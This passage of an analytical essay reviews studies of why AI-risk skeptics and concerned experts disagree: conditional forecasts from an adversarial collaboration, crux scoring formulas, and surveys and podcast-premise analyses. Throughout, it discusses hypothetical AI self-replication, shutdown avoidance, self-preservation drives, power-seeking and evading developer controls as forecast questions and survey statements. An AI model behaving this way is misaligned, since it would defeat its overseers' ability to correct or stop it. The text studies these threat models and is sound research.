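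The skeptics don't seem to have fully taken in the second style. That survival needs many things to go right is the one argument on the researchers' list of the concerned group's points that has no counterpart in the skeptics' summaries of them. (Only Yael had named it in the final survey, so the omission may be an accident.)

Rosenberg and colleagues think the disagreement about AI partly reflects broader differences in worldview. Both groups agree that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. Skeptics apply the label to the claim that a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years will disappear within decades, while concerned participants apply it to the claim that people will go on living safely beside something smarter than they are. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly,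 and the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

Evidence can change these starting points. One concerned participant cut their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* in driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought. Like the skeptics, this participant used a historical comparison to set a probability, but chose a more alarming one.

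The groups were more deeply divided over how far to trust theory. The concerned gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, and the skeptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated. Gus said he had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be highly skeptical of them. This difference concerns how far to rely on a model of AI risk, so it could remain even between two people who agreed on every node and link in the model.

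The evidence for a worldview explanation is suggestive at best. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that if the groups disagreed only about facts about AI, learning new facts should have brought them closer. But they acknowledge that discussion and online comments gave participants little new evidence about the future. Two people who disagree only about how hard alignment will be could also talk for eight weeks without changing their minds. The researchers also found so much variation within the groups that they thought they were probably measuring many worldviews rather than two.

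The selection of participants makes the worldview explanation harder to test. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how common either way of thinking is among experts, and it provides little evidence about people with estimates between 1% and 10%. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, who built their records mostly on questions about the next two years or less, where comparison with past events often works well. All the concerned participants were domain experts, many recommended by one funder and its contacts. Because only two skeptics were domain experts, we can't tell whether distrust of long arguments goes with doubting AI risk or with being a superforecaster.

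## Whether both groups would update in the same direction

The groups' conditional forecasts come closer than their arguments or overall forecasts to settling whether they accept the same causal links with the same signs. People who agree on whether an event raises or lowers the risk should usually move their forecasts in the same direction if it happens, even if one goes from 20% to 30% and the other from 0.1% to 0.2%. In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues collected conditional forecasts on 37 questions. Two were longer versions of other questions, and all but one of the 37 were about events by 2030.

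### How the researchers measured a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the research team turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four other questions.

For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be by 2100 if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each participant must believe if the event didn't happen. With C for the event and U for the catastrophe, the formula is:

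P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Rosenberg and colleagues use an imaginary forecaster called Alice to explain how they scored the answers. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case she would put the risk at 28%. These figures imply that she would put it at 15.7% if AI does not do this. The question is useful to her because the event is reasonably likely and either answer would change her estimate.

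The value of information measures how much someone should expect to learn from an answer. It uses logarithms because the researchers think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their figures for Alice match a standard formula for the expected reduction in uncertainty:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U | C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

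H measures uncertainty. It is zero when someone is certain and largest at 50%. Alice's uncertainty starts at 0.2173, and she expects the answer to the question to reduce it to 0.2128. The question is therefore worth 0.0045 to her, about 2% of what she would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Few questions in the study were worth much more to the concerned group.

The value of discrimination measures how much the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030. Without such growth, Alice would say 0.1% and Bob 0.7%. They disagree about the risk almost entirely because Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They would nearly agree once they knew whether the growth had happened, so the question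 gets 99.3% of the highest possible score.

For two forecasts p and q, the researchers ask how much each person would gain in accuracy, on a logarithmic score, by adopting the other's view if the other were right. The two gains add up to:

D(p, q) = (p − q) × [log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))]

The value of discrimination is two people's current disagreement minus their average disagreement after they learn the answer. Calculating that average requires a single probability for the event, so the researchers take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A negative value means the two should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

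### The best crux closes about 5% of the gap

The strongest crux among the questions participants forecast was whether ARC Evals or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. One of the two versions of this question would reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next-best question would do so for only seven pairs.

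The middle pair on this question was Blake, the skeptic who distrusted long chains of argument, and Yael from the concerned group.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, before any answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if there is such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if there is no such finding | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

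A positive finding would make both Yael and Blake more worried, but it would push their views further apart, because Yael's worry would increase much more than Blake's. Their views would move closer only if no such finding appeared, and then only because Yael had become less worried.

The geometric mean gives the finding a probability of about 22%. At that probability, the pair's expected disagreement falls by 5.35% on the logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the average gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7.

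Even this small narrowing depends on whose probability we use for the event. Weighted by Yael's own 31.5%, Yael's two conditional forecasts average 22.9%, which is Yael's current forecast. They have to, because nobody can consistently expect new evidence to lower their forecast on average. The expected gap shrinks because the calculation uses a lower probability for the alarming outcome than Yael does.

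The same question would reduce disagreement much more for some other pairs. It would remove about 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a skeptic, and Riley, a concerned participant. Flint gives the finding a 1% chance and Riley gives it 55%. If the finding never came, Riley's forecast would drop from 30% to 24%.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why no question about 2030 did better. Seven years may be too short to reveal much about the rest of the century, and the project may have missed better questions. Participants may also have imagined different events for the same question. For example, someone who already fears AI may picture a system that resists being switched off by powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless case that technically meets the question's criteria.

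The value of discrimination is therefore a poor test of whether people share a causal model, because it depends on how far each person would move and how likely they think the event is, as well as on the direction they would move. For example, a generally accepted theoretical solution to the alignment problem would lower concern in both groups, yet the middle pair should expect to disagree slightly more after learning whether one has been found. To compare directions, we have to count how many people in each group would become more concerned and how many less.

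### Counting the directions

An appendix to the study lists how many members of each group would become more concerned, less concerned, or neither if each event happened. Eight of its 37 rows are unreliable because some of their labels seem to be swapped.

For example, the row for a war between major powers shows all seven concerned respondents becoming less worried, but elsewhere in the study the concerned group's median risk is 40% if such a war happens and about 19% if it doesn't. The row for the "Muehlhauser policies", a set of AI policies, shows four of five becoming more worried, but according to the text the group would unanimously become less worried. Swapping the two labels would remove both conflicts.

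The rows for an intergovernmental AI safety body and for progress in information technology conflict with the medians in the same way. Four neighboring rows, on AI's skill at forecasting, robotics, coding, and writing articles and apps, probably have the same problem. According to the text, the advance in robotics would make every concerned participant more worried, but the robotics row shows this for only four of five. The correct labels are easy to guess, but the published text doesn't confirm every swap, so the counts below omit all eight rows.

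For the other 29, let's say that a group mostly doesn't move if at least half of its respondents would keep the same forecast. Otherwise, the group moves in whichever direction more of its respondents would.

| If the event happened | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups lean toward more concern | 10 | AI writes and deploys better AI without permission; a large model shows it can deceive experts for a sustained period |
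| Both groups lean toward less concern | 3 | A theoretical solution to alignment; AI regulation; a collapse in AI investment |
| One group moves and the other mostly doesn't | 8 | Leading alignment researchers halve their estimates; superforecasters expect technology that could kill everyone |
| Neither group mostly moves | 5 | Faster US economic growth; required testing of AI systems before deployment |
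| The groups lean in opposite directions | 3 | Explosive economic growth; public concern; AI kills growing numbers of people (one-hour version) |

On 13 of the 16 questions where both groups moved, they leaned the same way. This is good evidence that the skeptics and the concerned don't have opposite theories of what makes AI dangerous. However, the groups are small, and sometimes only five people from a group answered. The 13 also include both versions of the METR question, so they cover only 12 different events.

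The next table gives the individual counts for some of these questions, in the order more concerned, less concerned, no change. The medians are for each group's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe with and without the event.

| Event | Concerned: counts | Skeptical: counts | Concerned: medians | Skeptical: medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find replication and shutdown avoidance (one hour) | 8, 3, 0 | 9, 0, 2 | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
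| AI writes and deploys better AI | 8, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 1 | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| Theoretical solution to alignment | 0, 8, 0 | 0, 7, 3 | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI regulation | 0, 11, 0 | 0, 6, 5 | 18% / 27.8% | 0.10% / 0.14% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0, 8, 0 | 1, 2, 6 | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Technology that could kill everyone | 3, 1, 4 | 5, 0, 2 | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
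| Explosive economic growth by 2070 | 5, 6, 0 | 5, 2, 4 | 26% / 19.8% | 0.50% / 0.10% |
| AI kills growing numbers (ten minutes) | 6, 2, 0 | 6, 1, 1 | 37% / 23.3% | 0.32% / 0.10% |
| AI kills growing numbers (one hour) | 3, 4, 0 | 8, 2, 1 | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| Public concern | 2, 3, 0 | 7, 1, 3 | 25% / 20.5% | 0.13% / 0.12% |

The medians can show a different pattern from the counts, because the person in the middle of a group may not change their forecast, or may be a different person in each column. For example, the skeptics' median for an alignment solution stays at 0.10%, though seven of the ten who answered would lower their forecasts.

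### Where the groups agree

Much of the agreement about bad news is unsurprising. Few people would be reassured if an AI built a better AI and released it without permission, so agreement on a question like that rules out only a few unusual opinions.

The METR question rules out more, as James's answer shows. He was the only skeptic who didn't think the three abilities were likely to be dangerous. He argued that a model might only barely have them, or might have them and never harm anyone. He also expected a positive finding to make people work harder on alignment and safeguards. His fellow skeptics could have reasoned the same way, but nine of the 11 said they would be more worried. Their median estimate of the risk would be ten times as high with the finding as without it, so most of them accepted a causal link with more than a negligible effect.

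The two sides' medians would also be closer in relative terms after such a finding, differing by a factor of about 25, compared with about 228 without it. A skeptic who says the danger is only theoretical is therefore partly claiming that nobody has demonstrated these abilities yet, and could accept the concerned group's link between them and catastrophe if someone did.

Strict AI regulation would make 17 of the 22 participants less worried, and the other five wouldn't change their forecasts. None would become more worried, even though strict rules could be a bad sign, since governments might pass them only after AI had done something frightening. The skeptics thought this regulation was more likely than the concerned group did, with a median of 50% against 36%. That fits the skeptics' greater confidence that society will respond well.

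### Where only one group moves

The answers to eight of the 29 questions would mostly change one group's probability estimates and not the other's. For seven of these questions, the skeptics' estimates would stay mostly the same.

The clearest example involves five alignment researchers: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. If at least three of them said by 2030 that their risk estimates had halved, all eight concerned respondents would be less worried. Most skeptics wouldn't change their forecasts. Gus said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, and if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them when they changed their minds.

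Concerned participants also gave great weight to the possibility of a language model that never describes violence, whatever anyone types into it, and still performs well at other tasks. The question required theoretical reasons to trust the result, and Ume thought this would take very advanced methods for understanding what happens inside a model. All eight concerned respondents would lower their forecasts, while seven of nine skeptics wouldn't change theirs. The concerned group was forecasting what would follow from a breakthrough in understanding AI, but the skeptics may have been thinking only of a minor improvement in content filtering.

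Only one question would change mainly the skeptics' forecasts. It asked whether top superforecasters in 2030 would give a more than 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100. If they did, five of the seven skeptics would be more worried. Half of the eight concerned respondents wouldn't change their forecasts, and that group's median is 25% either way.

This fits the groups' dispute about how hard it is to kill everyone. Many skeptics think a catastrophe would require a sufficiently lethal technology that is not yet available. Someone who expects a superintelligent AI to invent whatever it needs has already assumed that this technology will be available. Both can treat lethal technology as a cause of catastrophe, but a separate forecast about that technology adds little for the concerned participant.

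Learning whether four peer-reviewed papers showed AI models developing the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts would not move most participants in either group. Among those it would move, four skeptics would become more worried and three concerned participants less worried. Ume expected little effect because such a demonstration wouldn't be very difficult. Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show this, and he thought the result would just make people unwilling to trust AI to act on its own.

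### Where the groups lean opposite ways

The three splits between the groups are much weaker evidence than the 13 agreements. The result on public concern rests on five concerned respondents, three of whom would be less worried and two more worried. But the concerned group's medians move the other way, from 20.5% without the event to 25% with it.

The question about AI killing people described two separate events by 2030 with large and increasing numbers of deaths. When participants spent ten minutes on it, both groups leaned toward more concern. When they spent an hour, the skeptics still leaned that way, but four of seven concerned respondents thought the deaths would make an existential catastrophe less likely. One concerned participant put the risk after such events at 90% and another at 6%, so the median is a poor summary of the group's views. The change between the ten-minute and one-hour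 answers also makes it doubtful that either set of forecasts is stable.

One possible explanation is that a disaster like this both reveals danger and provokes a response. Riley made almost the same point about the METR question, saying that a positive finding would make good policy more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer. "I don't know how it all washes out," Riley said. Zoe and Wesley, also from the concerned group, thought the finding would be reassuring overall. Zoe thought so because it would show that people were testing AI well enough to discover the behavior.

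Explosive economic growth divides people in a similar way, but mainly within the groups. The study defined it as growth of more than 15% in world output in any year before 2070. Of the 22 participants, ten would be more worried if it happened, eight less worried, and four no more or less worried. Stella thought such growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful AI. Hank, a skeptic, thought sharing AI's inventions around the world might leave society more open to disruption. Xander would be less worried because humanity would have survived a year in which superhuman AI almost certainly existed.

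The concerned group still expected to learn more from this question than from any other. Its members thought explosive growth mattered a great deal but split six to five on whether it would be good or bad news. When a skeptic and a concerned participant disagreed about this, each would often find people in the other group who shared their view.

### Evidence is not the same as a cause

Updating in the same direction still doesn't establish that the two groups believe in the same causal link. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have taken the conditional question to be about either how the event itself would affect the risk or what they could infer from its occurrence about the world in 2030. Based on the participants' written reasons, the researchers think most read it the second way, so they decline to draw many conclusions about whether participants thought any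 event would be good or bad in itself.

An event can make both groups more worried without being a cause of catastrophe. The skeptics' most valuable question, for example, asked whether the median superforecaster from the institute's 2022 tournament would, in 2030, put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Both groups would be more worried if this happened, presumably because they would think the superforecasters had seen something alarming. A causal diagram might have an arrow from that discovery to the superforecasters' opinions, but it wouldn't need one from their opinions to catastrophe.

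People can agree on every causal link and still update in opposite directions. In an invented example, two experts both think there is a 20% chance that AI will be hard to control. They put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if it is hard to control and 1% if it isn't. They also agree that a serious accident would make people more careful and halve either risk. They disagree only about how likely an accident is in each case.

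| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident if AI is hard to control | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of an accident if AI is easy to control | 5% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe after an accident | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if there is no accident | 5.5% | 8.4% |

Both experts believe that an accident itself reduces the risk, because it prompts a response. The first expert also sees an accident as strong evidence that AI is hard to control, which outweighs the benefit of the response, so this expert becomes more worried. The second thinks accidents are nearly as common when AI is easy to control, so an accident is weak evidence and the response matters more. This expert becomes less worried, even though the two causal models have the same nodes, arrows and signs.

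The splits over deaths caused by AI and over explosive growth could therefore come from different parameters in a shared model. And when two people become more worried after the same event, one may think the event itself is dangerous while the other thinks it is only a symptom. To find out which view each person held, the researchers would have had to ask a second question, such as how the risk would change if someone made the event happen and everything else stayed the same.

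### How far a forecast of 0.1% can move

Many skeptics also started with very low estimates, which limited how much they could expect to update. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. So when skeptics say that the answer to a question about 2030 would probably not change their estimate much, this may simply follow from their low starting point.

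Skeptics have even less room to lower their estimates. A skeptic who becomes half as worried goes from 0.1% to 0.05%, a change that is easy to ignore in a ten-minute forecast. Some of the many skeptics recorded as not moving on good news may have seen it as good news but not bothered to adjust their number. They could therefore appear indifferent even when they agreed with the other group about the direction of the update.

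The counts, by contrast, treat very small changes the same as large ones. Blake's move from 0.196% to 0.22% counts as "more concerned", just as a tenfold increase would.

Very low forecasts also make mistakes easy. Suppose a skeptic gives an event a 20% chance, says the risk would be 1% if it happened, and puts the overall risk at 0.1%. The first two answers imply an overall risk of at least 0.2%. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 logically inconsistent forecasts, about 2% of the total. They had no way to check whether the remaining conditional forecasts were accurate.

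People may be poor at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but a few lowered theirs substantially during the project, when politicians and the public began paying more attention to AI in the spring of 2023.

### What later events would have to show

Real events can test these predicted updates only if people agree that an event answers the question. For the answer to be yes, METR or a similar group has to conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. A test in which a model copied itself would be relevant, but it wouldn't settle whether the model could also do the other two outside the test.

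The criteria for avoiding deactivation also vary in difficulty. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study, a reader asked whether it would be enough for a system's surviving copies to start new ones automatically. Another criterion described a system that breaks into secured private computing clusters and runs across them. The reader thought this would be much harder for leading models because they need specialized hardware. The reader also thought that people would need a team of engineers to do it. Forecasters who gave different probabilities may therefore have been thinking about different feats.

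Unauthorized actions by AI agents bear most directly on another question, about developers who disable or destroy one of their own systems after it seeks power. Qualifying behavior includes hacking, taking over large amounts of computing power, opening a bank account, manipulating people and evading developers' controls. An agent that broke into another company's computers on its own initiative would show at least one of these. But the system must also have cost at least $10 million to develop, and its developers must try to disable or destroy it, which might require more than stopping one run and adding a safeguard.

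Nine of the 11 skeptics said they would be more worried if developers had to do this, as did three of the five concerned participants who answered. If it happened, researchers could ask the same people for new forecasts and see whether their views had changed as they predicted.

A positive answer to either question could come at any time before the end of 2030, but a negative answer can come only at the end of that period. Most of the expected agreement on the METR question depends on a negative answer, so the groups could move further apart for years before they get the evidence expected to bring them together.

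## Experts stating their own premises

In the studies described so far, researchers wrote the steps or events and experts supplied the probabilities, so we can't tell which steps the experts would have named themselves. Two later studies come closer to showing this. In one, AI experts rated nine statements taken from interviews with other AI researchers. In the other, language models picked out the premises that podcast guests gave for their conclusions about AI. Neither study gave anyone a chain of premises to fill in.

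### Nine statements from interviews

Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of the recipients had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and members of a Cambridge fellowship that supplied most of the AI safety researchers. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Only 87 respondents reached the last third of the questionnaire.

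The statements came from 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, presented AI researchers with standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their views. Field used the language model Claude to extract the objections, then turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

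| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
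| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

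Three of the statements are about steps in a causal model of AI catastrophe: whether AI systems will have goals, whether advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and whether people can stop a system that misbehaves. Most of the others are about timing, priorities or the size of the risk. No statement covers how the steps fit together.

The ratings also don't show whether someone denies a causal link or only thinks it is weak. People who think turning an AI off would work 99 times out of 100 should disagree that we can *always* do it, and so should people who think it would never work.

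Safety researchers and academics gave similar ratings to the statement about self-preservation, with means 0.36 points apart. Their means differed by 1.64 points on turning AIs off and by 1.70 on whether people overstate the risks. If these averages are representative of the two groups, the groups disagree less about whether dangerous drives will develop than about whether people could stop a system that had them. But the safety researchers' means are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from just seven people.

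### Tools and agents

Field found that people who expected AI to remain a tool without goals were also more likely to think that we can always turn it off and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People who expected self-preservation drives to emerge were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view.

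Respondents' preferences about development correlated with these beliefs. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted anyone to build AGI rated it 1.8. We can't tell whether confidence that AIs can be turned off makes people want AGI sooner, or whether people who want AGI find reasons to believe AIs can be turned off.

The two views are groups of answers, and most respondents needn't belong to one camp or the other. Field counted two answers as connected if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least 20% of respondents must have given answers from both groups, since 43% said that people overstate the risks and 77% said that researchers should be concerned about them.

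The tool view removes a node from the causal model. If AI systems never have goals, conflicting goals can't lead to catastrophe. The 37% who agreed with the statement therefore disagree about the model's structure with experts who think AI systems could have goals. They might still fear AI for other reasons, because people can do a lot of harm with a tool.

Some respondents brought up those reasons when Field asked them an open-ended question about the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said the misconception was that the danger comes from rogue AI, and that it comes instead from slow harms to society such as fake news, growing inequality and more military confrontation. Another was more worried about unethical corporations than about an evil AI. A third said the misconception was that people can turn off AIs that behave badly.

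*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a much larger survey that relied on an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" More than 4,000 researchers answered, and the team reports that existential threats weren't the researchers' main worry. But asking people what worries them most can't establish what else they think is possible. A researcher who answers "misinformation" may accept every step of the argument for existential risk and still consider the whole chain unlikely.

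### A step most respondents didn't know

Field also measured how well respondents knew instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith's reviewers had argued over. The survey paper defines it as the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objectives. For example, staying switched on helps an AI whether it designs medicines or manages a railway.

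Field gives inconsistent figures for how many respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence". According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the results section, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. In a table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, so the abstract's figure is too low. Among academics, 70% had at most heard of it.

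A respondent can believe in instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Since 63% knew at most the term and 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, at least 14% of respondents must belong to both groups. They think advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives, but their reason may not be instrumental convergence. For example, a researcher might expect AI to pick up a survival instinct by imitating people, and so expect an AI trained on other data not to have one. A researcher who accepts instrumental convergence would instead expect almost any capable system with goals to protect itself.

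It is harder to say that people share a node if they have never considered the event it stands for. If the node only adds detail between a cause and an effect that they already accept, their model may be compatible with one that includes it. But if they think capable AI is harmless because they have never considered that it might resist being switched off, adding the node could change their conclusion. The only way to know whether they would accept the node is to explain it to them and ask.

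In the mental-models approach, if the expert diagram includes instrumental convergence, many of Field's AI experts might have the same knowledge gap as lay people. Such a diagram may therefore represent the knowledge of AI safety specialists better than the beliefs of AI experts in general.

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting its premises. Of the respondents who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% expected AI to remain a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

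These correlations are weak evidence for Field's explanation, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The few safety researchers in the sample also account for some of the pattern, since they know the terms and worry about the risk.

Field tested this explanation more directly with a small experiment in the same survey, which randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three discussed dangers from advanced technology, including one by Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents' ratings barely changed whichever text they read, which gives the explanation little support. This result doesn't rule the explanation out, because one short reading can teach only a little about a new field. But the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had weeks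 to learn the arguments and remained skeptical.

### Extracting premises from podcasts

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what people said without being given statements to rate. It uses 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a long-form interview show with many guests from AI research and the technology industry.

Language models first summarized each guest's statements about the risks and effects of AI. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately listed the guest's conclusions and the premises that supported each one. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two lists and decided on the final version. This produced 1,943 relevant conclusions, each typically supported by four to seven premises.

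The language models also added premises that a guest had left unstated but seemed to need. About three quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one added premise. Almost a third of the causal premises were added, so some links in the guests' causal models are the language models' interpretation.

Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types, most of which roughly match parts of a causal model.

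| Type of premise | Example from the podcast | Closest part of a causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | The present state of a node |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | The probability or timing of a node |
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages from other AIs | A link, with its sign and strength |
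| Definitional | Claims that nobody can test are speculation rather than science | The meaning of a node |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | None |

The premise types match the distinction between structure and parameters only loosely. "AI assistants will block manipulation" sounds like a forecast but is also a claim about what the assistants would cause. The causal type includes both claims that a link exists and claims about how strong it is, so we can't tell from a count of causal disagreements whether people disagree about structure or parameters.

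To check the models' work, two doctoral students extracted conclusions and premises from 30 of the summaries themselves, then looked at what the models had extracted. In November 2025, at least one of the students was only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 chains. When they repeated the check on the same summaries in June 2026, after changes to the system, both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, and neither found anything invented.

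This check covers only the step from summary to premises. The students didn't compare the chains with the original conversations, or check whether two guests really contradict each other and whether a contradiction is causal or factual. For those later steps, Koçak and colleagues report only how often the models agreed with each other. In the debate on existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict in 74% of cases and matched it to exactly the same premises in 60%.

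### What opponents disagree about

The corpus contains 209 conclusions about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, which gave 9,222 pairs, and left out 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs (82%) as conflicting, meaning one speaker couldn't consistently hold both conclusions.

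The models then found 19,499 divergences, which are incompatible claims about the same proposition. They classified 12,761 of these as roots, meaning they don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. The others would disappear if the speakers settled a root.

Some types of premise are more common than others, so Koçak and colleagues compare each type's share of the divergences with its share of all the premises in the same pairs. If people disputed every type at the same rate, the two shares would match.

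| Type | Share of premises | Share of all divergences | Share of roots | Roots compared with premises, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 36.9% | 40.1% | +11.5 (+6.4 to +16.9) |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.3% | 25.7% | +15.0 (+11.1 to +19.0) |
| Factual | 38.6% | 18.7% | 19.0% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 16.1% | 11.1% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 3.1% | 4.0% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

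Causal claims are the largest class of root disagreement, and forecasts are the most overrepresented. People mention many facts but rarely disagree about them. Even with thousands of pairs, the intervals are wide because the pairs aren't independent. They all come from 193 conclusions, each of which appears in many pairs.

The high causal share may not be specific to existential risk. Koçak and colleagues analyzed debates about employment and human relationships in the same way, and causal claims made up 38% and 42% of the roots. The share of forecasts varied much more, from 11% for relationships to 48% for employment. Causal disputes may be common whenever people argue about technology, or the models may label disputes as causal too readily.

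The comparison with the share of premises could also exaggerate the pattern, because two speakers can only contradict each other on a proposition they both address. Specific facts, such as how hard it is to build a bioweapon, often come up in only one of the two chains, while broad claims about what AI will do are more likely to come up in both.

Some forecasts may disagree as much because they were made in different years as because they came from different people. A guest who said in 2019 that they saw no sign of superintelligence might say something else now, but the models could pair the 2019 statement with a warning from 2026.

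All but 49 of the 7,526 conflicting pairs contain at least one divergence. Since a divergence requires both speakers to address the same proposition, this suggests that optimists and pessimists are talking about the same events. Yet they disagree about causal claims more than anything else. The two sides could still share a causal structure if they dispute only how strong the links are, but not if one side denies the links. We can check this in the published examples, though only for a few pairs in detail.

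### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, concluded on the podcast that people overstate the catastrophic risks from AI, which gradual development and countermeasures can manage. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, concluded that controlling superintelligence is effectively an unsolvable problem in the long run and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models extracted 15 premises for LeCun and eight for Yampolskiy, and found seven divergences between them. The last column below gives an interpretation of what each divergence is about.

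| Type | LeCun | Yampolskiy | Apparent dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, root | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | Perhaps none, as both can be true |
| Causal, root | If some AIs go rogue, people can use good ones against them | With existential risks there is no second chance | Whether defensive AI can prevent the worst outcome |
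| Factual, root | Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs | With existential risks there is no second chance | The same question, argued from history |
| Causal | Gradual progress lets engineers add guardrails step by step | Permanent safety requires software with no bugs for a century or more | How well guardrails work |
| Factual | Some AI designs can include a rule to obey humans | Verification can approach certainty but never reach it | How well guardrails work |
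| Causal | Better AI systems are more controllable | A self-modifying system can store code elsewhere, so guarantees fail | Possibly the sign of a link |
| Causal | Engineers made turbojets safer over decades | Controlling superintelligence forever is like perpetual motion | Which analogy fits |

It is doubtful that the first root divergence is a contradiction, since an AI system could improve gradually and still reach a stage where it modifies itself. In the models, the last four divergences follow from this one, but settling whether progress will be gradual wouldn't settle whether a guardrail can constrain a system that rewrites its own code.

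The other two roots of the disagreement both involve Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance. LeCun thinks a dangerous AI may appear but that people may still defeat it with other AIs, while Yampolskiy thinks some failures would be final. If they agreed on whether people could recover from a serious failure, both roots would probably disappear, so they don't seem independent.

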